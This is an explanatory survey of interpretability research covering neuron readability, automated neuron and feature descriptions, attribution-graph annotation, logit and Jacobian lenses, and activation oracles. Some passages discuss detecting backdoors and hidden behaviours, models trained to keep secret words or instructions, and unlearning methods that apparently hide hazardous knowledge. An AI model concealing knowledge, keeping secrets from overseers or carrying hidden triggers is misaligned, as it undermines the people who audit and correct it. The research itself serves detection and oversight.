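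Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector into words. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is a narrower claim than that each neuron has one meaning. Explaining why "John" appeared on a particular prompt still requires finding out which of the neuron's triggers was present. But the finding does help with explaining circuits, because a later neuron receives only the earlier neuron's output.

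Shone and Dunlap's other two findings answer older objections. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, whereas earlier research had suggested that the same vector might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 25. They also confirmed earlier evidence that models spread facts over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. However, these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

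The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had similarly found that SAE features did worse than trained classifiers. Neurons have the advantage of needing no dictionary or labels. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

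A more distinctive use is to compare each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap did this for models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, which are responses to a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hide it.

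### Readable neurons and understood models

Other studies have favoured different units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* rated randomly chosen learned features as easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image network AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of the network's function and were harder to understand than those based on principal components. This does not refute Cammarata, who argues partly that newer architectures have cleaner neurons, because AlexNet dates from 2012. But it does show that neurons are not automatically the best units just because the network contains them.

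Cammarata's essay divided researchers. One at OpenAI called it an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two far less favorable reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

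Both comments came before the measurements of November 2026, which address part of Potts's complaint. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they count different things. A neuron can have one clear function while nobody knows how hundreds of thousands of such neurons together produce an answer. Arora and colleagues similarly say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit found with their method still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways of grouping neurons and better automatic descriptions of the neurons and groups.

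## Describing neurons, features and circuits in words

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add millions of learned features, so people cannot describe every unit by hand. Researchers use language models to write the descriptions instead. They usually collect the texts on which a unit is most active, ask a language model what those texts have in common, and measure how well its description predicts the unit's activations on other texts.

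The idea of describing neurons in words comes from work on image networks. Network Dissection (2017) compared the parts of a picture where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled "sky", "wheel" and so on, and gave the unit the label whose regions overlapped most. It could find only concepts that people had already labelled. MILAN (2021) learned from descriptions written by people and could produce phrases that nobody had listed in advance. MAIA (2024) is a language-model agent that forms a guess about a unit, tests it by generating or editing pictures, and revises it. Goodfire used similar agents to describe neurons in language models.

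### The explainer and the simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the procedure to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much more capable GPT-4 to do the describing. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out how it worked:

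1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, find the five excerpts with the highest activations. Show them to GPT-4, here called the explainer, as a list of tokens and activations, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description and some new excerpts to a simulator, which is also GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
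4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two over all tokens,

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (p − p̄)² ),

where a is the real activation, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction makes no difference.

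Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and the test text contains "Don't stop now" and "the bus stop". One description of the neuron is "the word 'stop'", and the other is "'stop' after 'don't'".

| | Don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

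The first description scores 0.56 and the second 0.97. But if the text ended with "the bus left", the two descriptions would lead to identical predictions, and both would score 0.97. This is more likely in practice, because Bills and colleagues scored each description on five excerpts with very high activations, which would all contain "don't stop", and five random excerpts, which would seldom contain "stop" at all. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, uses a similar example to argue that simulation scores favour descriptions that are too broad. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, had found a "don't stop" neuron during the original project and was the first on the team to notice the problem.

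The team published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The average score was only 0.151. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

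A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that the explainer or the simulator did poorly. Lee and colleagues showed that the explainer was part of the problem, at least for weaker models. The original prompt put a number after every token. They instead showed the excerpts as ordinary text, followed by a list of the most active tokens. This raised the average score of GPT-3.5's descriptions on their sample from 0.17 to 0.21 and cut the prompt's length by more than half. GPT-4's descriptions scored the same with either prompt.

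### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to process every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed easier tests for the learned features of sparse autoencoders. These features are inactive on almost all text, so they thought predicting when a feature is active mattered more than predicting how strongly. They therefore treated a description as a yes-or-no classifier.

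One scoring method is detection, the passage-by-passage test that Tigges and colleagues later used on neurons. Another is fuzzing, in which a language model uses the description to judge whether the right tokens in a passage have been marked. The surprisal score measures whether the description makes a passage easier to predict, and the embedding score uses a small text-search model to measure how similar the description and the passage are. Neither of these two scores requires yes-or-no answers from a model.

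| Score | What it mainly rewards | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the right tokens and how active they are | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | the right kind of passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | the right tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | words that the description makes likelier | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | similar subject matter | about $50 | 0.32 |

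The human ratings cover only 81 features, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The costs of the first three scores assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Comparing two scores can show why a description does well. A description that names the right word but not the context in which the word matters can do well at fuzzing and noticeably worse at detection.

By these measures, learned features were considerably easier to describe than neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token. This was a large part of the argument for sparse autoencoders in 2024, before Goodfire reported much better results for neurons.

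### Trained explainers

Paulo and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama model to write the explanations. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce trained a model specifically for this task (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) and used it to describe every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at both positive and negative activations.

Their biggest improvement came from writing many descriptions of each neuron and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The poor ones mentioned official documentation, technical terms or the idea of stability. The best one listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". A person skimming the excerpts, which were in several languages and on unrelated subjects, could easily have missed the shared letters.

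Scoring dozens of candidate descriptions per neuron with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to output the activations directly. They then trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions so that it would write good ones more often. An untrained explainer needed about 150 attempts to match the trained one's results with 50. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

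Choi and colleagues compared the machine's descriptions with descriptions of 100 neurons by a human expert, who was one of the researchers. The machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and try again, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine wrote 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine kept a smaller lead, scoring 0.38 to the expert's 0.34. The researchers warn that a trained simulator may pick up associations between wording and activations that no human reader would make, so a description could score well without telling people much.

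### What the strongest activations leave out

Choi and colleagues based their descriptions on the 10 to 20 texts that activated a neuron most, and scored them mainly on texts of the same kind. High scores therefore show little about the neuron's weaker activity. That activity can matter, because the neurons that contributed most to a behaviour sometimes had activations well below the top range. Choi and colleagues also found "Bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

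Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of examples affects descriptions of learned features. They wrote one set of descriptions from the strongest activations and another from examples across the whole range, then tested both sets on passages from every tenth of the range. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were short and specific, and they were better at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive. But they missed many of the weaker activations, and their average scores were lower. Testing only on the strongest activations, as earlier tests mostly did, would not have revealed this problem.

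Drawing examples from the whole range also produced some descriptions that were too vague to be useful. A model asked what 40 very different passages have in common may answer with something like "nouns in various contexts". A given collection of texts also may not activate a feature often enough to describe it. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in one large sparse autoencoder were never active, and another 15% were active no more than 200 times.

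### Describing a unit by its effects

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description covers the texts on which it is active, and its detection score was only 0.6, not far above guessing. The feature presumably activates when earlier layers have computed that such a word is likely to come next, so a description of its inputs would have to summarise that whole computation.

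To score descriptions of effects, they had the model write text with and without extra activation of the feature, and asked how much more probable the description z became for a second model that had read the altered text:

S = average of log p(z | altered text) − average of log p(z | normal text).

The change must be the same size for all features, because a strong enough push makes the model repeat one word, which makes any feature easy to describe. On this measure, features of a trained autoencoder scored better than those of an untrained one. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better than those with high ones, which fits the idea that some features look meaningless only because researchers examined what activates them rather than how they affect the output.

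In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods that take little compute and describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj passes the feature's vector through the unembedding and lists the tokens that score highest. TokenChange increases the feature's activation and lists the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer then turns the list into a description. These descriptions were especially good for steering, and combining them with the usual ones gave better descriptions overall. Both methods can describe only what single tokens can express, and the researchers' test of a feature's effects was noisy.

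Many explainers now use both kinds of evidence. Neuronpedia offers one, *np_max-act-logits*, that uses the text around the strongest activations and the ten tokens the feature favours most. But in Anthropic's test on similar-looking features, the favoured tokens hardly helped Claude Opus 4.7.

### Checking the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of OpenAI's high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, each with a score of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron was active on everything its description covers and on nothing else.

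For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covers and put them into sentences. On average, 64% of these activated the neuron. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that the descriptions covered 50% of them. The two percentages combine into a single score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 for randomly assigned descriptions. The descriptions do contain information about the neurons, but they are far less accurate than one would expect from a score above 0.8.

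Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the same problem as in the "don't stop" example: random excerpts seldom contain the words that would expose a mistake. If a description wrongly includes "2001", and one excerpt in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will. Their own test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

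They then tested whether the neurons do anything with the concepts in their descriptions. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to "2001". The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verb tenses and places, and swapped the activations of neurons with matching descriptions. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping randomly chosen neurons, and only the descriptions that mentioned numbers did better.

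The swaps failed even though suitable neurons existed. They worked much better when the researchers chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. OpenAI had acknowledged that its descriptions don't cover what happens after a neuron becomes active, so this test requires more of them than OpenAI claimed, but it still matters to anyone who hopes to use descriptions to find which neurons to edit. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, but Arora and colleagues later found such a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the one that switches between a state and its capital.

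Part of the difficulty is that ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better, though few people could then read the explanations at a glance.

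### Good scores without the description

Later tests may also measure descriptions less well than they seem to. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried to score well on existing test data with simple rules that use neither the description nor the words of the passage.

The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia. When a feature is active on a passage, the software marks the tokens with strong activations. When it is inactive, the software marks random tokens, and it decides how many by counting all the active tokens in the other passages, including weak ones. The inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. Chen's rule is told how many marks the inactive passages have, and answers "no" whenever it sees that number. The measure is balanced accuracy,

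½ × (share of active passages right + share of inactive passages right),

so guessing gives 0.5. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the counting rule got 0.969. The language models that had done the test properly got 0.838. A version of the rule that had to infer the number from the marks themselves got 0.902 on another 500 features, against 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation tests have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia's stored examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the active ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen predicted the excerpt's true average activation for every token in it. This gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. So a simulator could beat GPT-4 using only the neuron's average activation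 in each excerpt, without any information about which words it responds to.

Language models do not necessarily exploit these shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer hinted at the answer, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. In a separate simulation test on newly cut passages, a commercial model called Jev achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was evidently using the descriptions. Chen did not find that the shortcuts changed which features or autoencoders score highest, but the test for changes in the ranking of features was weak. When Chen planted a shortcut on purpose, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

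The results mainly undermine the scores as absolute numbers. A fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is little evidence of a description's quality if counting marks gives 0.97. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score a rule can get without the description. Chen also cites two other studies from 2026 in which sparse autoencoders scored almost as well as usual with random transformer weights or random feature directions.

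### Attribution profiles

To explain a circuit, researchers also need to know what each part does on the prompts being studied, which may be only a fraction of what it does in general. *ADAG* (2026), by Arora and three colleagues, automates this for attribution graphs made of neurons. It describes groups of neurons by what activates them and what they do on a chosen set of prompts.

The usual evidence about a neuron is local, consisting of the token on which it is active and the words that its output vector directly favours. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this evidence is adequate only for the inputs of neurons in the first three layers, where the last eight tokens account for most of what drives a neuron. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on text further back. A neuron can also affect predictions further on in the text. For more than half of the predictions examined, the first-layer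 neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position.

ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile for every prompt, which consists of two lists:

input from token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

effect on candidate answer j = m · ∂logit(j)/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and x(i) is the embedding of token i. The first list shows which tokens made the neuron active, and the second shows which answers it raised or lowered. Both include indirect effects through other parts of the model. The slopes come from RelP, which Arora and colleagues had used to find the circuit.

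Neurons belong in the same group, or supernode, if both lists are similar. Let A be the similarity of two neurons' inputs and C the similarity of their effects, each at most 1, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on a prompt is

2AC / (A + C).

Suppose "Dallas" activates two neurons in nearly the same way, so that A = 0.9. If both raise "Austin" and C = 0.6, their similarity is 0.72. If one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, C is zero and so is their similarity. An ordinary average of A and C could still have grouped them, and their effects would then partly cancel when someone changed the whole group. ADAG averages this similarity over all prompts where both neurons are in the circuit, and a standard clustering algorithm forms the groups. People still choose the number of groups.

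This keeps opposing neurons apart. At most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods applied directly to the profiles. But the groups are not sharply separated, and many neurons could apparently have gone into a neighbouring group almost as well. On a measure where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones, they scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

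### Describing a group of neurons

ADAG describes a group's inputs and effects separately. For the inputs, it uses the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues trained, highlighting the tokens that drive the group. For the effects, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a description from the prompts and candidate answers. Each answer comes with a number from −10 to 10 for how much the group raised or lowered it. The same model then predicts these numbers from the description alone. ADAG scores both kinds of description by the correlation between predicted and real values, and keeps the best of several attempts.

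The researchers compared the machine's descriptions with an expert's for the eight groups that people had put together by hand for the Dallas question. On inputs, the expert scored 0.779 on average and the machine 0.774. On effects, the machine scored much higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. The test was small, and the machine again had more attempts, with 20 for each description.

ADAG recovered the main steps that people had found when it was run from start to finish on questions about capitals. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off individually.

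In a less familiar case, the prompt comes from a user who is in a hurry, has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. In tests, 28% of its replies were harmful. The researchers applied ADAG to more than 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and switched off or doubled one group at a time.

| Label | Neurons | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
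|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The thirteen neurons in the first group respond to the word "pills" and, as their label suggests, do much to prevent the bad advice, although 21% of the replies became incoherent without them. The second group responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice. Few people would have guessed that this word matters so much. Two other labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group should have led to more harmful replies, but there were none. There were twice as many without the "unsafe pill advice framing" group, although its label suggests there would be fewer. This may be because ADAG traced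 these circuits only from the first token of the reply, so the labels reflect each group's effect on the opening, while the table shows the effect on the whole reply.

### Annotating graphs from descriptions alone

Grouping the nodes of one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried the simplest alternative, which was to give GPT-5 mini a list of feature descriptions and ask it to group them.

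The method uses transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It is then given the prompt, Gemma's most likely answers and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and proposes groups. Next, it assigns the remaining features in batches, then merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. It can leave features out at any stage, and it is instructed to ignore most punctuation and grammar. It is not given the connections in the graph. The process costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with almost 600 features.

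Patel and colleagues compared the groups with human-made ones, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group and then took two tests. It had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Who made the groups | Right feature (chance 10%) | Right texts (chance 50%) |
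|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

These figures measure how recognisable the groups are from their descriptions, not how often GPT-5 mini put the same features together as people did. The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it consists of matching descriptions, and GPT-5 mini forms its groups by comparing descriptions. People may group two features with quite different descriptions because the features play the same role in the graph. In the second test, which uses the texts themselves, the difference almost disappears. The automatic groups therefore seem about as coherent as human ones.

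A test on 100 questions like the one about Dallas is more informative, because the expected middle step is known. In 97 of them, GPT-5 mini formed a group for the right state or country. In two it missed the relevant features, and in one the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found.

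When annotation takes little effort, researchers can look through many graphs without knowing what to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. They reviewed ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Groups of features for rivers and streams were active although the sentence does not mention water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. It may instead simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, and the graph alone does not show which explanation is right.

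## Turning activations directly into text

These descriptions cover fixed parts of a network, such as neurons, features or groups of them. Several other methods aim to describe what the model represents at one word of one prompt. They turn a single activation, the residual stream at one position and layer, into text without first dividing the network into parts. The simplest produce only lists of single words.

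### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding U to a residual-stream vector h from an earlier layer:

scores = U · norm(h).

The highest-scoring tokens are what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026) gives an example of the logit lens applied to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens lists words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model may well have identified the spider earlier, but the lens could miss this because it assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one. This assumption fails in early layers, where the lens often returns gibberish.

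### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference between layers. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the output vectors of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at that position and at every later one. These slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, which they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

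J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

They then insert the average into the logit lens:

scores = U · norm(J(ℓ) · h).

The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one context. The numbers in this made-up example measure how much a small push along one direction in a middle layer raises the logits of two words.

| Text | "spider" | "eight" |
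|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A story set in a cellar | 0.5 | 0 |
| An article about silk | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The direction seems to mean "eight" judging by the first text alone, but the average across texts favours "spider". An older method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix that predicts the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer and miss the unspoken step before it.

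On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens lists "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens lists anything relevant. But in roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens's lists, like the logit lens's, are mostly noise.

A word may appear on the list without affecting the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They measured how far the activations pointed along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the answer that fits the swapped-in word the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

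Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

These directions make up only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply that step. They split each direction into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

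### What the model loses without these directions

In their broadest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of Sonnet 4.5's layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. At the strongest of three ablation levels, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

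They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

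The fourteen tasks alone don't establish Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that the model needs these directions for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. Most of the tasks the model could still do without them offer a choice of answers or a passage to copy from, while the ones it failed require it to produce the answer itself. The model did worse on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice exams, though both test knowledge of facts. Anthropic therefore overstated the results when it announced that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions."

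A narrower experiment, in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French", is better evidence. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks required the model to produce text, but only naming an author depended on the direction for the language's name.

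### Doubts about the J-lens

At Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda reviewed the work, and his team reproduced several of its findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda (2026) considers the swaps strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form many circuits can read. But he thinks the lens is only a rough way to read them. It can name only single-token concepts, and he expects it to miss some concepts and list others that are not there. He thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour and less useful for confirming them.

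A reader of the review tested whether the lens could detect when a model silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that uses only the words in the transcript, a smaller lead than the reader had required in advance.

The paper's title has also drawn criticism. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a hypothetical store that makes information available to many processes in the brain, and some theorists use it to explain conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises objections by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that Gurnee and colleagues drop most of the requirements of global workspace theory. He also points out that the much simpler logit lens already finds much of the same structure, as they acknowledge. Neither objection affects the results of the swaps.

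### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of words can't express a thought such as "the user seems to be testing me", so some researchers give the activation to a language model and have it reply in sentences. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They took activations from conversations in which the assistant had a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and trained a second model to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, using the instruction to determine the right answers.

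*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples. It reused the questions from LatentQA and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 60% of the examples, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and predicts the words just before or after them. These examples can be made from any text without labelling.

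An oracle starts out as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, one question mark for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching question mark, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|.

If h has length 10 and v is (30, 40), which has length 50, the method rescales v to (6, 8) before adding it. This lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, whose lengths vary widely.

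Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. It was right about hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The oracles had never trained on activations from models like these, and the secrets did not appear in readable form in the prompts.

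The oracles nearly always give an answer, even when they have little information. One remedy is to ask repeatedly and keep only the answers that agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers identified the secret word 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

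### Text inversion

An oracle can give a correct answer without detecting anything about the model's internal state. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Answers produced this way don't help interpretability, since anyone can already read the prompt.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked some of the tests that earlier papers had used, with questions about facts such as a country's currency. They compared LatentQA training and Patchscopes (which inserts an activation into a model without special training) with a model that received only the original text.

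| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA training | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Access to activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. On most questions, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as those from the LatentQA model. High scores on these tests are therefore no evidence against the LatentQA model working by inversion, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

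The model that reads the activations also has its own knowledge. To separate this from the target's knowledge, Li and colleagues taught a target model invented facts about invented people. Neither method recovered any of them. They then taught the facts to the reading model and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. The reading model still gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact, so it was evidently not relying on the target.

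Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people who were randomly assigned real foods and sports as favourites. Their oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained open models answered about 5% correctly. Broader training therefore seems to help an oracle detect some of what the target has learned, though not much in the open models.

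A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the model's state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They found neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both versions. An oracle that could detect the missing fact should have answered differently for the two versions, but the one they tested gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

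Text inversion can't explain one of the oracle's successes. When the model was pushed slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle, which received the activations, detected the push even though it was too weak for a language model to detect any change in the text.

Bauer and colleagues found that some of the poor results came from how people had used the oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, so on one test for flattery of the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the oracle gave "yes" a higher score when "yes" was correct than when it was wrong, and a measure based on these scores came to 0.83. Oracles also did better when given the last 50 activations than when given only the last one.

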